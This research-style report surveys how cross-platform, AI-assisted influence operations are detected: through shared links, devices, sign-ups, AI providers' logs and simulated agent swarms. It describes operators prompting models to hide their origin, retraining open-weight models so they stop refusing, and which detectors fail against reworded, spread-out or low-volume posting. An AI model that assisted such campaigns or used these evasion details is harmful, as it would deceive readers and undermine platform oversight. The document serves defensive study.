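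Agents with memory make it easier to give a persona the same job, family and opinions on every site. The influence-for-hire service that Anthropic found in 2025 used Claude to do this. However, the details that let a reader recognise the persona on a second site also let an investigator recognise it.

### Matching traces across sites

Links are the easiest trace to match because a web address is the same on every platform, but operators can disguise them. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that copied the websites of real newspapers, at first linked directly to its copies. After Meta blocked those links, it used ones that redirected readers through other domains, some with unrelated names. Investigators therefore have to follow each link to its destination before comparing it with others.

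Comparing whole domains also connects accounts that share different articles from the same website. This works best for obscure domains, since millions of unconnected people link to large newspapers. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024), for example, found coordinated accounts on X that promoted mock, duplicated or otherwise suspicious websites before the 2024 US election.

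Investigators can compare pictures and videos using perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a file. This method finds altered copies but not new pictures of the same scene, and an image generator can produce a new picture for each site.

Investigators can link accounts across platforms when operators reuse usernames or profile pictures. Meta's *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) describes a Chinese network of 4,789 Facebook accounts posing as Americans, some of which had the same name and picture on X. Many operations leave few such matches. Reddit listed 944 accounts it suspected belonged to the Internet Research Agency, but *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports only 20 exact username matches between the agency's Twitter and Reddit accounts.

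Matching posts by meaning is harder across formats, but it can work across languages. Multilingual embeddings represent a sentence and its translation with similar numbers. In *TeleTwin*, they exposed campaigns that posted often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Matching phrases doesn't work across languages. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, the Russian-language Telegram channel Rybar ranked last on a combined coordination score for all six events studied, partly because it shared almost no phrases with English-language channels.

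| Trace | After an agent rewrites the post | What can still break the match | Innocent explanation for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Unchanged | Redirects, or no link | A popular article |
| Domain | Unchanged | A new domain | Readers of the same outlet |
| Image or video | Unchanged | A newly generated file | A popular meme |
| Username | Unchanged | A different name on each site | A common name |
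| Wording | Mostly lost | Translation | A quotation or share button |
| Meaning | Mostly kept | A different argument for each persona | Supporters with the same view |

Rewriting a post also doesn't change the software used to send it. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* found centrally controlled networks by looking for third-party apps that shared many users. This worked because one pool of accounts was posting through several apps. Outsiders can use this method only where a platform reveals which app sent a post.

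### The 2024 US election study

Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024) tested cross-platform matching most directly, in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*. They collected public posts containing election keywords from Facebook, X and Telegram in May and June 2024, and looked for accounts that shared the same links or posted similar text.

To compare the links accounts shared, they expanded shortened addresses, left out accounts that had shared fewer than ten different links, and compared the rest using TF-IDF and cosine similarity, both within and across platforms. They then kept accounts that had both strong connections to other accounts and high eigenvector centrality, choosing the cutoffs by how densely connected the remaining groups were. They compared text only within each platform because differences in length and style made comparisons across platforms unreliable.

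| Platform | Accounts, pages or channels | Posts | Flagged for similar text | Flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 6,137 | 46,310 | 16 | 25 |
| X | 178,379 | 6.0 million | 221 | 764 |
| Telegram | 15,537 | 4.3 million | 57 | 233 |

Comparing links within each platform flagged only 19 X accounts and 33 Telegram channels. Even with the accounts flagged for similar text, these are a minority of the accounts flagged on each platform, so most apparently came from comparing links between platforms. This is consistent with single-platform searches missing coordination, but nobody knows how many of the additional accounts really worked together.

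The largest group connected X accounts to Telegram channels, while the Facebook accounts were mostly separate. This separation may be due more to the small Facebook sample than to how the campaigns worked. The sample contained about 15,000 different links, compared with 582,000 on X and 2.1 million on Telegram, which left far fewer chances to find a match.

The flagged accounts mostly promoted partisan websites, and some promoted Russian state-affiliated outlets. On Telegram, about 1% of the channels posted nearly half of all links to those outlets, and none of these channels belonged to a media organisation. Cinus and colleagues call this potential foreign interference. The pattern is a reason to investigate, but people who agree with Russian outlets also share their articles, and the study did not identify who ran the channels.

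The Facebook results show how the method can mislead. All 16 accounts flagged for similar text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network that was posting similar material on its own pages. Similarity networks can't show that accounts are inauthentic, although the study's title implies they can. The study also didn't cover images and videos, so it would have missed a campaign that spread mainly through them.

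### Habits that carry over to another site

In *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram During Political Turbulence*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) provide a baseline for ordinary news coverage. They examined 2,038 messages about Venezuela from nine news channels and found no two channels publishing nearly identical text, even when coverage surged in January 2026. This suggests that channels can cover the same events at the same time without copying one another. The lack of matches is fairly weak evidence, however, because the Russian outlet RT posted 71% of the messages, which left few opportunities for other channels to match one another.

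They also tried to compare Reddit communities. They had 246 posts from 67 days, but no day had posts from more than one community, so they could not make the comparison. This is not evidence for or against coordination.

Tian and Rizoiu asked whether an operation's working habits carry over when its topics and personas change. They trained detectors on Twitter accounts, without any Reddit labels, and tested them on 96 Internet Research Agency accounts on Reddit.

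| Evidence used | AUC on Reddit |
|---|---|
| Posting hours, weekly schedule, pace and types of action | 0.94 |
| Posting hours alone | 0.92 |
| Meaning of posts | 0.81 |

The detector based on meaning had scored 0.98 when researchers trained and tested it on Reddit alone, so its score fell much more between platforms. The agency's staff changed what they wrote for each audience but kept Moscow office hours on both sites. Post counts were misleading because the agency's accounts posted more than organic ones on Twitter and less on Reddit.

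Posting hours do not show which operation an account belongs to, though. A detector trained on Iranian accounts also did well on the Russian ones, because the two groups' working hours overlapped. Cutoffs also did not carry over from Reddit to Twitter. One that wrongly flagged 5% of organic accounts on Reddit flagged 99% of them on Twitter.

People ran these accounts between 2015 and 2018. Tian and Rizoiu did not test their method on operators who deliberately change when they post. Agents don't need to keep office hours, so a campaign that lets them decide when to post could lack the timing pattern the method relied on.

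The same study covered 938 Telegram channels. In a group of 23 that drew on many of the same sources, mainly Iranian news agencies, the median pair posted in the same ten minutes 1.35 times as often as expected by chance. When the researchers paired these channels with randomly chosen ones from outside the group, the figure was still 1.21. Shared news probably explains much of this overlap in timing, and the researchers do not claim that one organisation ran the group.

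### Researchers' access to data

Studies labelled "cross-platform" often have good data from one site and poor data from the others. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives* has Reddit data for only two of its six events, because the site's public search did not reliably return older posts. In the Venezuela study, researchers retrieved 37% of the comments in the Reddit threads they tried to download. *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (2026) mapped Italian student protests through links from Telegram to five other platforms, but could not show how accounts on those platforms connected to one another. Access can also disappear, as it did when Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool Cinus and colleagues had used to collect their Facebook data.

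Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers can also request non-public data if they need it to study systemic risks, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). National regulators assess these applications. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would meet their needs.

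This could help researchers study the same campaign on several large sites without depending on each company's goodwill. It would not have covered many of the small forums that Spamouflage used. Researchers with data from two platforms still have to work out which accounts belong together, and privacy rules may limit how much of this matching they can do. Vetting also takes time, so the route is better for studying past campaigns than for catching one before a vote.

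### Sharing indicators between companies

Companies can share indicators, which are specific clues such as a domain or an account name, without pooling all their logs. In the ring-road example, a company that discovers the false website can send the site's address to the other four. Each then has to examine only about eight accounts, half of which belong to the campaign, instead of its whole platform.

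After the Spamouflage investigation, Meta shared indicators with other companies and published some headlines for outside researchers to search for. It also published more than 2,000 Doppelganger domains. Sharing information is faster within one company. When Meta launched Threads in 2023, it blocked accounts linked to an earlier influence operation within 24 hours, according to Rosen.

Agents weaken some indicators more than others. A distinctive headline is of little use for detection if every site gets a new one, but a shared domain remains useful until the operation replaces it. Doppelganger kept registering new domains as Meta blocked the old ones. Blocking a domain on Facebook also leaves the website online, so Nimmo and colleagues argue for stronger action by the companies that register domains.

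Sharing also depends on someone finding the first clue and choosing to pass it on. It can spread mistakes too. If one company wrongly identifies a local campaign group's website as part of an operation, and the others act on the tip without checking, genuine supporters could lose their accounts on several sites.

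## Signals outside the posts: devices, sign-ups and AI providers' logs

Much of the evidence against an operation comes from sources other than its posts. Operators have to register accounts and run them from some device, and many also rent web domains or buy advertising. Each step leaves a record with a company, and writing or timing the posts better does not change that record.

### Many accounts on few devices

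Suppose the ring-road operation grows to 1,000 accounts on one site, run from ten phones with 100 accounts on each. The agents can give every account its own voice, hours and subjects, but the site's logs still connect each account to the 99 others on its phone. If someone opens even one account on a second phone, investigators can trace it to the 100 accounts there. The operation would need 250 phones to have only four accounts on each, as a family might.

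Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a scam network that showed this pattern on a far larger scale. More than 500,000 Facebook accounts and Pages posted AI-made pictures and emotive religious or political messages, mostly in public Groups. The network told people who responded that they had won a prize, moved the conversation off Facebook and demanded a fee. The accounts appeared to come from many countries, but the operators ran a disproportionate share of them from a small number of devices, and Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria. The posts also contained coded strings, which the operators probably used to track their campaigns. User reports were of limited help because people often mistook the posts for ordinary junk.

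A shared device does not prove deception, because families share phones, strangers share library computers, and a marketing agency may legitimately run dozens of accounts. Device evidence is most useful against operations that need huge numbers of accounts, but influence operations often need far fewer. Eleven of the twelve influence networks whose sizes Meta gives in the same report had fewer than 150 accounts, Pages and Groups.

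### Accounts that have done nothing

Meta's second case involved more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, mostly created in Pakistan, that had posted little or nothing, so behavioural classifiers had almost no activity to analyse. A similarity network also fails for accounts that have never reshared anything, because their vectors contain only zeros and calculating cosine similarity would mean dividing by zero.

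The names helped expose these accounts. A program had apparently generated the names without following the conventions of Hindi, and Meta's example is roughly equivalent to calling someone "SSSSS KKKKK". The registration data also differed from those of ordinary new accounts, in ways Meta does not specify. A script had created the accounts in bursts.

Meta believes the operator was storing the accounts so they would look established when somebody used them. One group probably creates such accounts and another deploys them, although Meta could not rule out a single operator. Influence operations can use similar suppliers. A network promoting Russian interests in France and Africa, which Meta also removed, appears to have got some of its fake profiles from account farms. Finding stored accounts early could therefore stop a campaign before it posts anything.

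Names probably won't remain a useful clue, since a language model can easily produce plausible Hindi ones. The volume of sign-ups is harder to hide, because even if the operator had spread them evenly over a year, the network would have added about 1,600 accounts a day.

### Domains, payments and careful operators

Domain registrations can expose an operation before it reaches anyone. In Taiwan, scammers imitated the parcel-delivery pages of well-known convenience stores and registered slightly altered web addresses whenever Meta blocked the old ones. Meta compared newly registered domains with the scammers' patterns and blocked more than 10,000. It then traced where the domains appeared and found thousands more linked accounts and other assets. This method depends on sites imitating a known brand, which a false news site with an invented name doesn't do.

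Payments can conflict with the identity an operation presents. The International Burke Institute, a Russian operation posing as an Israeli think tank, spent about $6,400 on advertising aimed largely at France, paying mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. An unexpected currency is a reason to look more closely, though Meta does not say that it led to the discovery in this case. Many operations also spend too little to leave much payment evidence. An Israeli influence-for-hire network with more than 1,200 accounts spent only about $100 on advertising.

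Careful operators try to remove technical indicators as well. One Iranian network used clean devices and proxy servers, which hide where internet traffic comes from. Another assigned separate staff and devices to each of its invented news brands. A Russian network registered accounts with phone numbers that matched its personas' supposed locations. Meta caught all three but does not explain which mistakes exposed them.

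### What AI companies can see

A social network sees only the finished comment. If the operator used a hosted model, which runs on the AI provider's computers, the provider also receives the request that produced the comment. Over several weeks, the provider's logs may contain drafts, plans and progress reports, along with details of the customer's account and connection.

The Burke Institute's operators used VPNs, services that disguise a connection's location, because OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia. But they wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Readers of the English comments could not see that instruction. OpenAI also had the text of the comments and found posts that used it on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram.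 Meta found the part of the network on its own platforms after OpenAI shared information.

Even so, OpenAI saw only part of the operation. Its models had not written the articles on the institute's website, and the operators had copied 34 of the 36 that investigators sampled. Other operators divide their work among several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. Each company may then see one task and miss the wider campaign.

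A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows that an AI provider's logs can reveal an influence operation, and that refusing to help may not stop it. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report listed the campaign's hashtags, and OpenAI found one of them on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. Its models did not appear to have produced the posts.

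Staff may exaggerate in progress reports to impress their superiors. OpenAI could not confirm many of this user's claims, but it found the hashtag, which supports the account of the Takaichi campaign. Another update is credible partly because it is unflattering. Of the more than 50,000 posts it recorded on Western platforms, fewer than 150 had received over 300 shares or comments.

### Models that operators run themselves

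The same user claimed that teams in one Chinese province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. When an operator does this, the prompts never reach the developer, so the developer has no conversations to search and no account to ban. The operator can also retrain the model to stop it from refusing requests.

When an operator does everything on a private model, social networks still have evidence from the devices and sign-ups its accounts need. But investigators can't see the plan in an AI provider's logs or get tips like the one OpenAI gave Meta. OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back for help with the paperwork. Cases published by AI companies therefore probably overrepresent operators who are careless or who depend on hosted models.

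A rented server is a partial exception because the company that owns it may keep records. But those records might not include prompts, and the company may have no team looking for influence operations.

### Proposed defences and what exists in 2026

Schroeder and colleagues want to make operations more complicated and expensive to run, and easier to discover. They do not expect any defence to stop every swarm.

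They first propose continuous detection with public audits. Platforms would scan live activity for improbable coordination, and researchers would test the detectors against simulated swarms so that the detectors did not learn only from past campaigns. Meta already runs automated detection continuously, but public auditing is much less developed. The European Union has a voluntary code on disinformation that covers fake accounts and bot-driven amplification, according to disinfocode.eu. In March 2026, signatories published their first reports since the code was recognised under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). The act's audits also begin to cover the code in the 2025–2026 cycle, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports. Auditors can check whether a company kept its promises, but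 that does not measure how many swarms its detectors miss.

Schroeder and colleagues also propose optional "AI shields" for users, which would score how likely a post is to come from a swarm, then label, down-rank or hide it and briefly explain why. Reddit has introduced a label for automated accounts that it permits, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. This measure is much more modest and would not label covert personas.

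Reddit has gone further towards the third proposal, stronger proof that accounts are authentic. It asks accounts that show signs of automation to verify that a person is behind them, and may restrict those that fail. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks use Face ID and passkeys, cryptographic keys that people usually unlock with a face, fingerprint or code. Such a check is good evidence that somebody unlocked a device, but it does not establish that they run only one account or wrote the account's posts.

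The fourth proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil-society groups and international bodies that would standardise evidence and publish verified incident reports. The nearest equivalent is the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, launched in February 2026. All 27 EU member states take part, according to the European Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience*, but the centre's platform for researchers and civil society was still recruiting members in November. Governments and EU institutions therefore play a larger role in the centre than in the observatory Schroeder and colleagues describe. The Brussels Times' *MEPs do not want EU anti-disinformation body to be purely 'symbolic'* reports that members of the European Parliament are calling for binding legislation and a dedicated budget.

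Finally, Schroeder and colleagues want to make fake engagement less profitable. Platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms spread, discount synthetic engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. The EU code already includes commitments to keep advertising away from disinformation, but the financial incentive remains. The fact-checking network EFCSN reports that its member Maldita.es found 550 TikTok accounts with more than 5,800 AI-made videos of protests that never happened. The people running them aimed to qualify for TikTok's monetisation programme, so a rule on payments could discourage them, but it would do little to stop a government that pays for its own campaign.

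### Objections to the defences

Platforms may be reluctant to search thoroughly for fake accounts, because these can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users who cannot recognise them are unlikely to leave in protest. In early 2025, platforms cut their commitments under the EU code's predecessor by 31%, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. Schroeder and colleagues reply that platforms would also lose money if swarms drove people away, but they expect companies to keep manipulation at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it. They therefore suggest making action a legal requirement and excluding platforms that do not comply from advertising markets or app stores.

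A government could abuse that power to punish platforms it dislikes. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this danger and note that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation. As safeguards, they propose public audits, a focus on coordination instead of truth, and commercial penalties in place of biased judgement calls. These only partly solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide that a platform has failed, and removing its app would affect all its users, including the government's critics. The EU centre has no such power, but press-freedom groups have already asked for robust safeguards in how it is run, in Free Press Unlimited's *We call for a European Centre for Democratic Resilience*.

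Detectors can also mistake genuine movements for operations, as *TeleTwin* found on Telegram. Swarms could make this worse by learning to imitate the bursts of activity that real movements produce. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting mistakes. An optional label does less harm than a wrongful ban, but it could still discredit a protest in the few days when the protest matters most. Swarms could also file false reports to get their opponents labelled.

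Account verification could expose dissidents and whistleblowers who need to hide their names, and exclude the millions of people online who have no identity documents. Schroeder and colleagues propose accounts that are verified but anonymous. Reddit says it will use systems that hide a person's identity from Reddit and their username from the company doing the checking, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. This could protect a whistleblower if both companies keep to the arrangement, but it does not help someone who lacks the required document or device. A dissident may also not trust any identity service within their government's reach.

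### Cyborg propaganda: real accounts, central text

Even a perfect identity check would not stop cyborg propaganda, in which real people post AI-written text from a central source. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a campaign works.

An organiser enters one instruction in an app, such as "oppose the new tax bill". A language model drafts a different message for each participant, based on the instruction and the participant's background and past posts. The participants receive a notification, edit the draft if they wish and post it under their own names. The system can then measure the response and adjust the next instruction.

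Parts of this already exist as commercial products. Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting on LogiVote, a platform that writes unique comments for users to post from their own accounts and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They also cite leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm whose system profiles political targets and generates propaganda. LogiVote is the better example because the GoLaxy documents, as Kunst and colleagues describe them, are evidence of automated writing and targeting but not of volunteers who post the results.

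The table compares such a campaign with one that uses invented personas. It assumes that the volunteers take part openly under their own names and use their accounts normally.

| Evidence | Agents running fake accounts | Volunteers using an app |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Invented | Real |
| Devices | Often shared | Each person's own phone |
| Sign-ups | Often in batches | Spread over many years |
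| Posting times | Varied by the agents | May cluster after a notification |
| AI provider's logs | Prompts, if the model is hosted | The organiser's prompts, if the model is hosted |
| Meaning of posts | A shared aim | A shared aim |

The first three checks find nothing wrong because the accounts are genuine. The timing and meaning of the posts may still reveal coordination, but a union that emails its members before a vote can produce the same pattern. Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires false identities, so the policy would not normally apply here. Readers may still be deceived, because they take thousands of posts for independent opinions when one organiser chose the message.

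Some participants may benefit from this arrangement. Kunst and colleagues give the example of local activists whose separate posts are buried under paid advertising, and of people who struggle to express their opinions persuasively. They argue that the tools would be defensible if poor and rich groups had equal access, participants could see who was behind an instruction and substantially change the text, and the organiser was publicly accountable. They think the commercial systems fail on every point. That is plausible for hidden instructions and unequal resources, but Kunst and colleagues do not measure how often participants rewrite their drafts, which matters a great deal in judging whether the posts are really the participants' own.

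Labelling AI text would not solve the problem. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but Kunst and colleagues point out that text reviewed by a human editor can be exempt. A participant's edits may remove watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a model leaves in its text, and an operator can avoid them by using an open-weight model.

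Kunst and colleagues would instead regulate the organiser. A platform would have to register, much as a political action committee does in the United States, and disclose its funding if it writes or selects the posts, directs their timing and targeting centrally, and takes payment from a political actor for doing so. Volunteers could keep posting without registering. The payment condition leaves a gap, because a party that built its own app would not need to pay an outside platform.

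## Simulated campaigns run by groups of agents

Researchers simulate campaigns because there is no clear evidence yet of autonomous swarms on real platforms. Simulation also gives them reliable labels, since they know every account in a campaign they created.

### Whether agents with a shared goal act alike

Planning hides a campaign only if its agents make different choices. Orlando and colleagues tested whether they do in a small simulated network modelled on X. Ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 agents were organic, with profiles taken from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election. Half of these sympathised with the campaign's message and half opposed it. All 50 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

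Each run had 50 steps. At each step, an agent saw up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half from others, and could post, comment, reshare, follow someone or stay silent. The researchers compared three conditions:

- Shared goal: each campaign agent knew the aim but not who else was pursuing it.
- Known teammates: each agent also had the names of the other nine.
- Group deliberation: the agents knew their teammates and, every five steps, reviewed how their posts had performed. Each proposed three recommendations, and an orchestrator ranked the five best-supported ones and sent them back to the group.

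They ran each condition three times. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Group deliberation | Organic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reshares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Share of their comments that went to teammates | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 | – |
| Share of possible links between teammates that existed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
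| Similarity of post texts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Co-resharing (similarity of the posts reshared) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Campaign agents mostly reshared one another's posts, even when they did not know who their teammates were. Each could reshare posts from 49 other accounts, nine of which belonged to the campaign. Teammates received 82% of the agents' reshares, compared with the roughly 18% expected if all accounts were equally active and the agents chose at random. Agents looking for posts that supported the candidate presumably found most of them on one another's accounts.

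The campaign agents also reshared many of the same posts. For two accounts that each reshare ten equally rare posts, a cosine similarity of 0.28 means they have about three in common, and 0.11 means about one. The agents' choices therefore weren't varied enough to hide them from a similarity network.

#### Knowing teammates compared with deliberating

Telling agents who their teammates were had nearly the same effect on who interacted with whom as letting them deliberate. Knowing their teammates accounted for the whole rise in resharing within the group and in the density of its network. It had less effect on other measures. For example, co-resharing rose by 0.07 between the first condition and the last, and knowing teammates accounted for 0.03 of that.

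Agents that knew who their teammates were often said they reshared a post because teammates had already engaged with it. This suggests that the agents coordinated by imitating each other. Accounts can therefore act together without central command, so investigators looking for a controller may not find one.

It is less certain that knowing their teammates caused the increase. Orlando and colleagues say that no condition gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in their appendix they describe the second condition as adding explicit instructions for coordination to the list of names. Some of the increase may therefore come from telling the agents to cooperate.

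The smaller differences are also uncertain because each condition was run only three times. Co-resharing rose by 0.03 between the first two conditions, while the reported standard deviations were 0.04 and 0.05. The researchers give a p-value below 0.001 for this rise, but they calculated it across pairs of agents. Pairs from the same run are not independent, because each agent belongs to nine pairs. The gap between campaign and organic agents is more reliable, since it is much larger and appeared in all three conditions.

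#### Better coordination left clearer traces

Text similarity and co-resharing, which are standard measures in coordination detection, both rose as the agents became better organised. Comments between teammates also became more positive, with sentiment scores rising from 0.68 to 0.79 and then 0.83, compared with about 0.63 for organic agents. An investigator might notice a group of accounts that is unusually friendly to its own members.

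The deliberations help explain the repetition, because the agents kept recommending similar tactics, including boosting posts that had already done well and using shared key phrases. One agent suggested that each member emphasise a different aspect of the message to reduce redundancy, but the group's posts still became slightly more alike.

A detector would therefore probably have found the better-organised campaigns more easily. But Orlando and colleagues did not run a detector, and they did not tell the agents to avoid detection. The experiment shows how agents promote something when they are not also trying to hide the campaign.

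Coordination helped the campaign spread. Organic agents reshared each campaign post an average of 0.75 times in the first condition, 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third. The share of original posts containing the hashtag rose from 42% to 47% and then 54%. More than 80% of the sympathetic organic agents adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts that contained it. Resharing a post with the hashtag counted as adopting it, so adoption does not necessarily mean agreement.

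The additional reshares did not come from a broader audience. The researchers measured audience diversity as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, so a higher score means engagement was spread more evenly among organic agents. The scores were 0.624, 0.616 and 0.613, with no significant differences. Organic agents also continued to write about one comment for every three campaign posts.

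### From posts to simulated beliefs

IO Factory, a framework in which a manager component guides the campaign agents, simulates a much larger population and tracks how a campaign affects that population's beliefs. The main runs had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign agents, called operators, all using the model Gemma 4 31B. One campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Another tried to reduce trust in public institutions.

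The researchers ran 13 matched pairs of runs for each campaign. Both runs in a pair had the same civilians, platform and rules, but only one included the operators and their manager. The other was a baseline that showed how beliefs drifted without a campaign.

#### The campaign's stages

The simulated campaign has ten stages. In the first three, operators study the population, draft narratives and establish their accounts. They publish no campaign material in these stages, so a detector that looks for campaign messages would find nothing. In the next four stages, they publish the first material, relay it, bring it into other conversations and amplify it.

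Operators then step back while civilians continue to encounter the posts. The manager reviews the results and can revise its guidance, return to an earlier stage or end the campaign. A final stage records the outcome. This is the complete outer loop, which was not documented in the 2025 influence-for-hire case. However, the simulation runs on software that reports every civilian's beliefs exactly.

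Operators cannot change those beliefs directly. A model proposes an action, and the software carries it out only if the rules for that stage allow it. If the action is a post and a civilian sees it, another model rates the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness. A formula then turns the ratings into a change in the civilian's belief. Keeping these steps separate prevents a campaign from appearing effective just because it posted a lot.

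#### The update rule

Each belief is a number from 0 to 10. One encounter with a post changes it by

change = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

where

- p is how persuasive the judge finds the post;
- τ is the civilian's trust in its source;
- u is a weight for how readily this civilian changes;
- r is a weight that falls when the civilian sees the same post again;
- λ is the rate at which this particular belief can change;
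- d is the direction in which the post pushes the belief;
- γ is the judge's confidence in its reading.

The software adds the change to the old value and keeps the result between 0 and 10.

Suppose a civilian's trust in public institutions is 5, and a critical post has p = 0.6, τ = 0.5, u = 1, r = 1, λ = 0.1, d = −1 and γ = 0.8. The change in trust is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.024, so trust falls to 4.976. If τ were 0, the post would have no effect, however persuasive it was.

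For repeated posts, r = max(ρ_min, ρⁿ), where n is the number of earlier encounters the software processed. If ρ is 0.5, the second encounter has half the force of the first and the third has a quarter, until r reaches ρ_min. These numbers are invented for illustration, but they show how small each step can be and why the total depends on many encounters.

#### Lift over the baseline

To measure a campaign's effect, the researchers subtract the average change in the baseline run from the average change in the campaign run. They call the result directional lift:

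lift = q × (change with campaign − change without campaign)

Here q is 1 if the campaign is meant to raise the belief and −1 if it is meant to lower it, so a positive lift always means the campaign succeeded. For example, if average trust fell by 0.4 with a campaign meant to lower it and by 0.1 without one, the lift would be −1 × (−0.4 − (−0.1)) = 0.3.

| Campaign aim | Lift | Encounters processed | Encounters that changed the belief | Civilian posts on the topic at the end |
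|---|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | about 495,000 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | about 495,000 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | about 597,000 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

On a scale from 0 to 10, these are average shifts of about 1.3% and 3.4% of the full range. All three had p-values below 0.001. The test treated each pair of runs as one observation, which is sounder than treating thousands of civilians as independent. With only 13 pairs, p-values this low mean the direction was very consistent. But under the rule, relevant posts from trusted sources move beliefs, so some lift was likely once enough such posts reached civilians.

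The campaign against public institutions had a larger effect even though it reached about the same share of civilians. In both designs, about 49% of civilians had a recorded interaction involving an operator. The campaign against institutions had about a fifth more encounters, but a much larger share of them changed the belief, and the average change was bigger. It also pushed civilians' views further apart, raising the measure of spread from 3.87 to 4.71.

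The amount of public discussion was a poor guide to a campaign's effect. Civilians wrote about Russia nearly three times as often as about eating insects, but beliefs about the two topics shifted equally. In that campaign, most of the shift in belief happened when operators first published material, before the relaying and amplification that coordination detectors look for. An investigator who waited for a topic to spread widely could therefore have missed much of the effect.

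Another run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, showed that the software can handle a campaign of that size, but the evidence about belief change comes from the smaller matched runs.

#### The coordinated-posting score

IO Factory also reports a coordinated-posting score of 1.000 for both campaigns in every run. The results list this score among other diagnostics of platform activity, but give no formula for it and no comparable score for civilians or baseline runs. It therefore doesn't prove that the operators were perfectly coordinated or that a detector would catch all of them. Because the score is the same for both campaigns, it also can't show whether one was easier to detect. IO Factory did not test a detector, so its evidence is limited to how a simulated campaign unfolds.

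### How detectors performed on planted channels

*TeleTwin* tests detection directly, which these simulations do not, by planting campaigns in real Telegram data and running five detectors on them. Each planted channel imitated the writing style of a real one. It published ten ordinary posts a day about the news, plus one or four promoting a fictional claim. The campaigns had five, ten or twenty channels and varied in wording, timing, links and the kind of claim. The study used 20 versions, each generated three times.

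The table shows the AUC for four campaigns of ten channels. The channels posted four campaign messages a day, except in the last column.

| What the detector compares | Copied text, posted together | Reworded, spread over six hours | Reworded and spread out, with a shared link | Vague claim in each channel's own voice, spread out, once a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
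| Links | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Posting times | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Similar words and phrases | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The detectors for identical text, links and posting times each worked only when the campaign left the trace that the detector was designed to find. Some scores were below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to rank organic channels as more suspicious than campaign ones. This may be because real channels sometimes copy one another, while the reworded campaign posts almost never matched exactly.

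Comparing words and phrases was more robust because a rewritten claim often keeps distinctive names, but its performance depended on the campaign's size. For reworded posts spread over six hours, the AUC was 0.63 with five channels and 0.95 with twenty. With ten channels, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.81 when the researchers planted the campaign in the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war, a period when ordinary channels were posting much more.

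Comparing meaning gave an AUC of 1.00 for all 18 versions that posted four campaign messages a day, including those with only five channels or with vague claims.

#### The effect of posting less

This success depended heavily on volume, as two otherwise identical campaigns show. In both, ten channels reworded vague claims and spread their posts over six hours. When each channel made four campaign posts a day, the ten channels the meaning detector ranked most suspicious all belonged to the campaign. With one post a day, an average of one of the top ten did, although the AUC fell only from 1.00 to 0.94.

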